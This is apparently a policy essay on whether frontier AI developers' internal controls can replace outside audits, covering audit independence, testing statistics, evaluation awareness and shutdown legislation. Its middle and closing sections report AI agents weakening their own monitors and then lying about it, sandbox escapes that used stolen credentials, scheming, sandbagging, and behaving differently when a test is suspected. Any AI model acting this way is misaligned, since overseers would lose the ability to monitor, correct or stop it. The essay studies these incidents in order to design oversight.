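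Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objected in a letter to the SEC that the proposal would make reduced disclosure and no attestation the default for about 81% of the companies it analysed. Georgiev argues that Congress designed the concessions for new companies as a temporary phase-in. According to Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*, commenters disagreed about how to balance lower costs against auditor oversight and other investor protections, and the SEC will weigh the issues they raised when it considers the final rules.

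The financial evidence therefore favours an outside check, but less strongly than the Gujarat experiment does, and the benefit may shrink once companies and auditors have learned good habits. Frontier developers are at an earlier stage, and where the law requires no outside audit of their safety controls, no ordinary audit backs up the managers' own assessment.

### Company staff acting for the regulator

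The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies heavily on employees of aircraft makers, authorising some of them to approve parts of a design on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, and the FAA could not do all their work with its own staff. But they depend on the manufacturer for their wages and careers.

This arrangement worked badly for the Boeing 737 MAX. Its flight-control software included MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people (House Transportation Committee, 2020). In each crash, false readings from a single sensor had activated MCAS repeatedly. The committee's majority staff blamed serious failures by both Boeing and the FAA.

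Boeing's authorised representatives approved much of the 737 MAX's design on the FAA's behalf, including work on MCAS. In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to assess independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate.

People inside Boeing had some of the missing information. According to Business Jet Traveler, the House committee found that a Boeing representative raised concerns internally in 2016, including about repeated activation of MCAS, but did not pass them on to the FAA. The concerns did not lead to adequate design changes. Boeing also knew that a test pilot in a flight simulator had taken more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation, a condition the pilot called "catastrophic". Federal guidelines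 assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* lists the simulator results among the information that Boeing withheld from its customers, pilots and the FAA.

In these cases Boeing's people had found the danger, but the reporting failed. A more skilled internal team would not obviously have helped. The independent regulator did not help, because it saw too little and had handed too many decisions to Boeing.

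The case is weaker evidence than an experiment. Investigators examined this aircraft because it crashed, and nobody has counted how often authorised representatives reported problems to the FAA and prevented an accident. The FAA has also delegated work to manufacturers for decades, during which flying became much safer.

Congress kept the system but tried to make the representatives more independent. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who will act for it, allows penalties for managers who interfere with their work, and obliges manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. An AI law could similarly protect a developer's internal auditors, let them report directly to a regulator, and bar the company from obstructing those reports. The auditors would still be an internal control, but the company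 would find it harder to withhold their findings.

### Outside tests of AI models

Outsiders have tested a growing number of AI models, and in a few cases people can compare their conclusions with the developer's. In October 2025 Anthropic published its report on the risk of sabotage by its models together with two reviews, one by an internal team whose job is to challenge the company's safety arguments and one by the outside group METR. Both reviewers accepted Anthropic's overall estimate that the risk was very low but doubted some of the evidence and reasoning behind it.

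An internal and an outside reviewer examined the same document and reached much the same conclusion, which is close to the comparison that matters most. But this is only one case, and METR had to rely heavily on the company's answers to its questions. Reviewers also face less pressure when they agree that a risk is low than when their findings would delay a release.

Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against using it, even inside Anthropic. Anthropic published this finding in the model's system card, a long safety report it released with the model in May 2025, and said it had largely fixed the underlying problem in the final version. Apollo had used some extreme scenarios and thought that many of the model's attempts at deception would have failed in practice.

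Apollo was willing to give a paying or cooperating developer advice that could have stopped a release. The public learned of this advice because Anthropic chose to publish it. A less forthcoming company could have kept it private, and nobody would know how often that happens.

OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Its own security staff had missed the flaws, and the government testers may have found them through skill or just by spending more hours searching. Nothing in the case suggests that OpenAI's staff had seen the flaws and kept quiet.

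OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models in 2025 and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models often declined to answer factual questions when they were unsure. A competitor has the expertise that audit firms lack and no wish to flatter the company it tests, but it may want to embarrass that company or go easy on it in the hope of similar treatment.

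These cases show that outsiders sometimes find real faults and sometimes disagree with a developer about how serious a problem is, but not how often either happens. Developers mostly decide which outsiders get access and what becomes public, so the published cases may be more favourable to the companies than the unpublished ones. They may also make outside testing look more useful than it is, because a test that finds nothing attracts little attention.

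### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 gives some idea of what happens when a law requires an independent audit of an algorithm but leaves most of the rest to the companies. Employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that they use such a tool. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes the law as one of the first in the world to require an independent audit of algorithms for bias.

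In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of how New York City enforced its AI hiring law. The review judged enforcement "ineffective", partly because the city handled complaints badly and made mistakes when it checked employers' compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's press release, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the city had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. An employer could therefore avoid attention by ignoring all its duties.

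RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, where the city's own agency had found one. Both sets of reviewers were public officials whom the employers neither chose nor paid, but their findings differed because the comptroller's staff looked harder. Independence does not make up for a careless check, and a developer's diligent internal team might well have done better than the city's agency did.

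The city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The comptroller repeated part of the city's work and compared the results, much as the back-checkers did in Gujarat. Without that review, the single breach in the city's own records would have looked like evidence that nearly everyone was complying.

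### Who picks and pays the auditor

Gujarat's old system failed although its auditors were legally separate from the plants. The table compares arrangements by the features that the experiment changed.

| Audit | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The regulator, seldom in practice |
| Gujarat, experiment | The researchers, at random | A central fund | Engineering colleges, by repeating measurements |
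| US financial controls, section 404(b) | The company | The company | An oversight board that can investigate and fine auditors |
| New York City hiring tools | The employer or the tool's supplier | The employer or supplier | The city, poorly so far |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Nobody routinely, though the attorney general enforces the act |
| FRONTIER Act verifiers (bill) | The developer, among licensed bodies | The developer | The Commerce Department, which can revoke a licence |

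None of the laws or bills in the table copies the Gujarat experiment. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of a smaller reform, which would have made companies change their financial auditors regularly, but Congress left it out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

India's national Environment Audit Rules of August 2025 provide for the random assignment of auditors, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. A government-appointed agency certifies the auditors and monitors their performance, as Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* explains. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that industries may also hire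 auditors to check their own compliance. If plants can use these audits instead of randomly assigned ones, they could again choose a lenient auditor.

The Illinois ban on payment tied to an audit's results removes only the crudest incentive, and the White House accord does less because it doesn't define "independent". The FRONTIER Act threatens to revoke a verifier's licence, and Gujarat's auditors nominally faced a similar threat. The Act's threat would work only if somebody repeated enough of the verifier's tests to catch a false or careless report.

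Random assignment would be harder for frontier AI than for textile plants, because an auditor needs months to learn how a developer works and very few organisations can do the job. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where the auditor has a lot to learn at the start. A state could, for example, assign auditors for three years and pay them from a levy on all large developers. The state could begin with back-checks, which need fewer qualified people because a back-checker repeats only a sample of the work.

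### An experiment for AI audits

There are too few frontier developers to divide into groups, as researchers did with plants in Gujarat, but researchers could randomise individual reviews. Participating developers would submit several hundred specific safety claims, such as that a safeguard blocks a stated share of dangerous requests or that staff respond to a certain alarm within an hour. Each claim would go at random to the company's internal audit team, an outside auditor the company picks and pays, or an outside auditor assigned by the researchers and paid from a shared fund. A separate team with full access would then repeat a random sample of the reviews without warning.

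The main result would be the rate of false passes, the share of claims that a reviewer approved but the back-check team found untrue. Comparing the internal team with the auditor the company picked would show how much it matters whether the reviewer works for the company. Comparing the two kinds of outside auditor would show the effect of letting the company choose and pay. Reviewers could also record their findings in a sealed log before writing their reports. Comparing the log with the report would reveal any problems they had found but held back.

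The trial would need more claims to detect a smaller difference. If false passes fell from 29% to about 5%, as in Gujarat, roughly 40 back-checked claims in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A fall from 10% to 5% would require more than 400 in each group. Both numbers would be higher if claims from the same company tended to have similar results.

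If the internal teams had as few false passes as the auditors the researchers assigned, the case for requiring an outsider would rest mainly on public trust. If auditors picked by the companies did no better than internal teams, the Illinois audit would need reform before anyone could cite it as an improvement on internal audit. Researchers should also record how many of the reported problems each company fixed, since plants in Gujarat cleaned up only where an honest report was likely to bring a serious penalty.

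The trial could cover only claims that a second team can retest. That team can measure a safeguard's success rate, much as an engineering college can measure smoke, but two honest experts may never agree on whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. Developers would also have to volunteer, and their reviewers would know that researchers were watching. The trial would therefore probably understate how much reviewers hold back when an important release depends on their answer.

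## Whether equal protection can be shown for an AI system

If a law let a developer replace its outside audit with internal controls that protect equally well, the developer would have to show what those controls are and how often they fail. Most developers have published little about either.

### What developers have promised

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework that did not mention a practice scored 0% for it, and a firm, detailed commitment could score up to 100%. Phrases such as "may consider" lowered the score. Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two others reviewed the scores.

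Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%. The table gives the results for the criteria most relevant to substitution.

| Criterion | Highest scores | Lower scores |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Microsoft 50%; Anthropic and G42 25% | Google DeepMind and xAI 10%; the other seven 0% |
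| Risk committee of the board | OpenAI and Naver 90%; Anthropic 25% | The other nine 10% or less |
| External audit and review | G42 90%; Anthropic 75%; OpenAI 50%; Cohere 25% | Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI 10% |

Seven of the twelve frameworks did not mention internal audit, the control a developer would most naturally offer in place of an outside auditor. Even at Microsoft, it was unclear whether the auditors examined AI risks or only checked that staff had followed procedures. Anthropic limited its outside reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". No company promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports. G42's high score for external review warrants some caution because SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped write G42's framework.

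The study scored companies on their written promises, so a company with excellent but unpublished controls would score poorly, and one that broke its promises could score well. An applicant could show its unpublished controls to a regulator.

Companies also change their promises. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it might show outside testers unredacted documents. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally and explained why at length. Stelling and colleagues note this change in a revised version of their paper but did not rescore the company. OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia, which all scored zero on internal audit, have since signed the White House accord, in which they promise an internal team to check their controls. A regulator that approved a substitute because of a strong framework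 would need some assurance that the company could not later weaken the framework.

### How many tests a low failure rate takes

Suppose the developer has a definite control to offer, such as a monitor that should block a forbidden action. The obvious evidence is a long series of tests in which it never fails. If the monitor's true failure rate is p, and the n tests are independent and representative of real use, the chance of seeing no failures is

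(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians commonly set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

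| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

Even 30,000 tests without a failure would only just reach the range that IEC 61508 sets for its highest safety level. They would not rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000 demands, which would mean about 100 failures a day in a popular product where the control faces a million demands a day.

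Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 give an idea of the results developers now achieve. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 39% for Mythos 5. If it had never done so, the tests would have ruled out failure rates above about 1 in 600. The model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping, so the 3.1% figure is useful for comparing models but is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5.2 would escape in ordinary work.

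The formula also holds only if the tests are independent. Developers often produce large test sets by varying a few scenarios, and a model that handles one version correctly will probably handle the others too. Survey statisticians make a rough correction for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each scenario and ρ measures how alike their results are. With 30 scenarios, 100 versions of each and a ρ of 0.5, 3,000 tests count as about 59 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20.

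Testing also depends on detecting the failures that occur. If an AI grader detects only half of them, the developer needs twice as many tests. If the grader always misses one kind of failure, as research on correlated model errors suggests it might, more tests won't reveal it.

Any result applies to the version the developer tested. New major models come out every few months, which leaves little time for each set of 30,000 tests. Developers also change tools and safeguards between releases. A developer can argue that little has changed since the last version, but OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

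The worst failures may never appear in a representative sample. OpenAI acknowledges that some are too rare to show up in routine use, or occur only under conditions that its tests do not cover. For example, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff trying out a model built for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-release tests had missed, and that the company paused access.

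OpenAI now also gives AI agents a lot of computing power to search for misbehaviour. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost data. This kind of search finds rare faults better than random testing does, but the cases it tests can't be counted in the formula's n, because the agents deliberately choose unusual ones. If they find nothing, the developer learns that the faults are hard to find, but not how often they would occur.

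### Models that recognise a test

The calculation assumes that a model behaves in tests as it would in real use, which several developers now doubt. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did, and that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra did, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

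Because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it, Anthropic also examines internal activity and has an AI judge rate how much awareness of a test influenced the model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's figures, in which such awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. A regulator would need to know whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, and by how much, but according to the post, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of either.

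The effect can run in either direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal experiment in which Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task that tempted it to. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1. The experiment used a single task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if a gap that large were typical, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 in tests would mean about 1 in 200 in use.

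By contrast, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that all six models they studied did worse in a safety test than in similar real situations. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the test measured whether coding agents respect warnings, and success rates were 10 to 37 percentage points lower than in real use. Infobae also reports that agents that correctly guessed the test's purpose succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 23% for those that thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions.

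In a follow-up experiment, telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its results, but telling it the evaluation's purpose, whether correctly or incorrectly, changed them substantially. This may also explain the result for Fable 5.2, because the added sentence hinted at what the benchmark measured. The comparison covers only six models, and the researchers could only approximately match tests with real situations.

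A developer therefore can't correct its test results by a standard amount. It would have to measure the gap for each model and each kind of test, which requires data on real use that don't exist before release. The tests still have some value, since OpenAI found that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use too. But they are more useful for deciding which of two models is safer than for showing that either fails less than once in 1,000 tasks.

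OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that a new training method reduced how often the model o3 withheld or distorted relevant information, from 13% to 0.4%. The company warned that the model's ability to recognise tests might have influenced these figures, and that rare but serious failures remained.

Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signals associated with noticing a test. The model then misbehaved more in some cases, but it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. A developer seeking approval for a substitute could investigate this effect by repeating the experiment and reporting its results with the signals suppressed.

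### A monitor within reach of the model

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its AI agents had weakened parts of the internal system that monitors them for misbehaviour. *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* (The Straits Times) reports that the agents were doing internal coding tasks, that one of them later wrongly denied what it had done, and that OpenAI did not place the incidents in its most severe category.

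OpenAI has suggested "benign" over-persistence as an explanation, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), but says it doesn't have a satisfying one yet. The company is investigating whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring, Ghaffary reports in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (2026).

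The agents' motives help predict what they will do next, but a monitor that an agent has weakened for innocent reasons gives no more protection than one it has sabotaged. The incidents also undermine the usual measure of a monitor's reliability, which is the share of time it is running. Suppose agents carry out 100,000 tasks and misbehave in 100 of them, and the monitor is off during 100. If the two are unrelated, the company should expect 0.1 cases of unwatched misbehaviour, because the monitor is off for one task in 1,000. If misbehaving agents tend to switch the monitor off, there might be 50 such cases, or 500 times as many. In both situations the company could truthfully report that its monitor was running 99.9% of the time.

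A developer that offered such a monitor as a compensating control would therefore have to show how it performs when a model misbehaves. Putting the monitor beyond the model's reach would be easier. The monitor could run under accounts that no agent can use, people could approve every change to it, and an alarm could alert someone outside the project whenever it stopped reporting. The developer would still have to test these barriers against its most capable model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already called it "very valid" to worry that models could come to disable or evade their monitors, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety*.

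OpenAI found and published these incidents itself, which counts in favor of internal controls. An outside auditor who relied on the monitor's records might have missed both.

### What a safety case would have to argue

OpenAI now plans to require a monitoring safety case for every category of work its agents do, and to shut down automatically any work that falls short, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues list three kinds of argument that developers of frontier AI typically use:

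- Inability: the model lacks the abilities it would need to cause the harm.
- Control: safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model had those abilities.
- Alignment: the model is unlikely to attempt the harm.

Recent findings weaken each of these arguments. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which is known as sandbagging. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic takes this possibility seriously in its 2026 risk report. OpenAI's October disclosure is a reason for caution about control arguments. If a model can tell that it is being tested, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence that it is aligned.

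Developers already write documents of roughly this kind. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes the threat and specific pathways to harm, explains how the company assesses the risk, and presents evidence, including how the company monitored training and how well the model can keep secrets.

A case for replacing an outside audit has to establish something different. An ordinary safety case argues that the risk is acceptable, whereas a substitution case must show that the risk is no higher without the audit than with it. A developer could prove that its model was quite safe and still not have shown that. At a minimum, the case would need to include:

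- what the audit is for, and which of its purposes the substitute serves
- an estimate of how many serious problems a competent outside audit finds and reports
- a comparison of the substitute with such an audit on the same material, including problems that would be expensive for the company
- the causes that could disable the safeguards and the internal reviewers together, including the model itself
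- the model versions and uses that the evidence covers, with an estimate of how test awareness affected it
- the observations that would show the argument to be wrong, and what the company would do if it made them.

Few developers have the basics needed to show equal protection. All twelve frameworks in the study scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company will tolerate. The highest score on measures against losing control of a model was 30%.

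The developer also needs a reader who can reject the argument. In a September statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026), OpenAI wrote that decisions about AI development should draw on evidence that people outside the companies "can examine for themselves".

### A worked application

A hypothetical law allows a substitute for a yearly outside audit if it gives at least the same protection. A developer applies to have its internal audit team do the audit for one family of models. All figures in this example are invented.

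A public agency with its own technical staff makes the decision. A levy on all large developers funds the agency, so its budget does not depend on the applicant. The developer must prove its case, and the agency publishes the application and invites objections.

The legislators wanted the audit to find faults and also to give the public an outsider's judgement. The agency therefore says it will approve the application only if its own staff recheck some of the team's work and publish what they find.

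To gather evidence, the agency hires specialists to plant 400 realistic problems in copies of the company's models, logs and safety files, including 40 whose fixes would delay a release. The internal team and an experienced outside auditor review all the copies separately.

| Who reported the problem | All 400 problems | The 40 that would delay a release |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 280 | 22 |
| Only the internal team | 48 | 2 |
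| Only the outside auditor | 40 | 10 |
| Neither | 32 | 6 |

The team reported 328 problems and the auditor 320. Before the trial, the agency decided to treat the team as equal to the auditor if it was no more than five percentage points worse. At the usual 95% confidence level, the results rule out a shortfall of more than about two points, so the team passes overall.

The team does worse on the problems that would delay a release, reporting 24 of them while the auditor reports 32. If the two were equally good, luck would produce a gap this large in the auditor's favour only about once in 50 trials. The agency can't tell whether the team missed the problems it left out or chose not to report them, but either would be a reason to refuse.

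The agency therefore approves part of the application. The internal team may take over the yearly checks of access controls, logs and incident response, and the outside auditor will continue to review the evidence behind each release. The approval has four conditions:

- The agency rechecks a random fifth of the team's work without warning and publishes the results.
- The team sends its findings to the agency and the board at the same time.
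- No AI agent can alter the monitors or records that the team relies on, and the company reports any attempt within 72 hours.
- The company tells the agency before it changes the team's budget, leadership or mandate.

The approval expires after a year, or earlier if the company releases a new model in the family or gives an existing one much wider access to computer systems. It is suspended immediately if an agent disables a monitor, or if the rechecks find that more than 5% of the controls the team passed do not work. The company must keep an outside auditor under contract who can take over. An expiry date is prudent because developers' confidence changes quickly. An Anthropic system card from September 2026 reported increased uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

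The example also shows a practical weakness in the second view. The trial needed an outside auditor, specialists to plant the problems and agency staff to run it, so in its first year the substitute would probably cost more than the audit. If approval lapsed with every new model, the developer might never recover the expense. The agency could reduce the cost by approving the team's methods for several successive models, with a smaller trial for each, but it would then rely on evidence from models that the company no longer sells.

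### Whether an outside audit could pass the same test

A developer could fairly object that nobody asks outside auditors for this kind of proof. Illinois will require an audit even though it has no evidence of how many problems auditors catch. To show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, an auditor would also need 30,000 tests, and the model might also recognise that it was being tested. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of its samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort.

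The objection is right, and for common faults it helps the developer. To show equal protection, the internal team only has to match the auditor, not come close to perfection. A test with a few hundred planted problems can show whether it does, as in the example. If the law accepts a shallow audit, a good internal team should match it easily. Legislators who dislike that outcome should require a better audit.

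For rare catastrophes, neither side can show that its check works, so the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. The consequences of a mistake are a reason to put that burden on the developer. Even the most thorough audits would cost little for a company that spends a billion dollars or more on AI. Keeping a useless audit would waste only the fee, provided that it did not make the company's own staff less careful, while outsiders would bear most of the loss if the company dropped an audit that would have caught a catastrophic fault.

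An outsider can also show that a developer's result is in doubt without proving a better one. OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6.2 Astra found little change in its biological abilities since GPT-6 Astra, but thezvi notes that an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Although neither result establishes how dangerous the model is, anyone who had seen only OpenAI's tests would not have known there was a disagreement to investigate.

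## Who should hold the means of shutting an AI system down

Neither a developer nor an auditor can prove that its checks would catch every catastrophic fault. It is easier to prove that a shutdown works, because people can order one and see whether the system stops. But a shutdown may have to work within minutes, after the developer's other controls have failed.

Shutting down an AI system involves ordering the shutdown, carrying it out, and confirming that the system has stopped. One company can do all three, or a law can divide them among different parties. People who argue about an AI "kill switch" often misunderstand each other because some mean the power to order a shutdown and others mean the machinery that carries it out.

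### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that the bill was still with the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing. It would apply to a company that offers such a system to others through a hosted service or similar interface and earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this leaves out a new model, which earned nothing the year before, and developers replace their best models every few months. The Department of Homeland Security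 could close the gap, because the bill requires it to update these definitions within 90 days and every year after that.

Each covered company would have to keep the technical ability to stop the model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend a suspicious account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The list does not include halting the training of a new model. When writing the detailed rules, the department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving a service to a backup or an earlier version.

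The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of these would count:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
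- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights.

An order requires an incident that has already happened, so a credible warning of a future disaster would not be enough. A model hiding one harmless action from a monitor would count as such an incident.

The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before giving the order, and the company would carry it out. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the department would get no direct access to developers' servers. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had obeyed. Officials would then verify compliance by audit, telemetry (data a system transmits about its own operation),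 on-site inspection or other forensic review.

A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime, and no reply within five days would count as a refusal. It could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Fines would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an order. A company that earns $500 million a year from its model takes in about $1.4 million a day, so even the lower fine could exceed that income. A much larger company might find it cheaper to pay the fines for a few days and keep its model running.

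The order and the verification would therefore come from outside the developer, but the developer would keep the shutdown mechanism. If a model had disabled that mechanism, the Secretary could not turn to anyone else to shut the model down.

The bill also requires officials to check that a company obeyed an order, but not to test the shutdown mechanism beforehand. Without a test, a mechanism that doesn't work can appear to be functional. The control-room screen at the Buncefield oil depot, for example, displayed an emergency stop button that nobody had ever connected. Under the bill, a technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This gives companies a reason to look for faults, but a company that never looked might discover the defect during an emergency.

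### The breach that prompted the bill

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had broken out of a cybersecurity test. According to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), they chained weaknesses in OpenAI's research environment and in the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and reached the test's answers there. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* notes that the models were running with reduced safeguards and that OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or its products.

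A shutdown switch helps only once someone realises it is time to use it. A later article, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), adds that the models roamed the internet unchecked for four days and used exposed logins on at least four public services.

In *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), Congressman Ted Lieu's office presented the bill as a response to this breach. Yet the bill might not have applied to it, since a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". As Broadband Breakfast points out, the breach began inside a test that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking, and it involved a model that OpenAI had not yet offered to anyone.

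Officials could argue that the test ended when the models escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI could answer that the words "other structured testing" are not limited to controlled environments. The exclusion rightly lets developers provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory without risking a federal order, but Congress could limit it to behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

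### A shutdown under existing law

Six weeks before the bill appeared, a US government order had already led to the shutdown of two AI models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone within hours. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, according to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

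Rozenshtein thinks Commerce most likely relied on export rules that let it impose a licence requirement by letter, without public consultation. Officials had never before enforced such controls to restrict access to an AI model.

David Sacks, by then a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious way around Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a narrow technique that had found a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find.

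Anthropic obeyed quickly although it thought the order was wrong. This is the best evidence so far that an outside order can work through a mechanism the developer holds, even when the developer disagrees. Neither Fable nor Mythos was resisting, so the case doesn't show whether such an order would work on an uncooperative model.

### Other shutdown rules and proposals

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", halting the training of a covered model and the operation of every copy and derivative they controlled. Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible ‘kill switch’* (2026) also describes the duty as limited to models that companies directly control. The developer would have decided when to shut a model down, following conditions in its own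 published protocol. The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines that a customer was using to train or run a model.

Newsom returned to the idea in September, when he ordered officials and experts to study an emergency shutoff. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* notes that the order did not require companies to install one. One proposal was to have an independent verification organisation continually check that the switch worked, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

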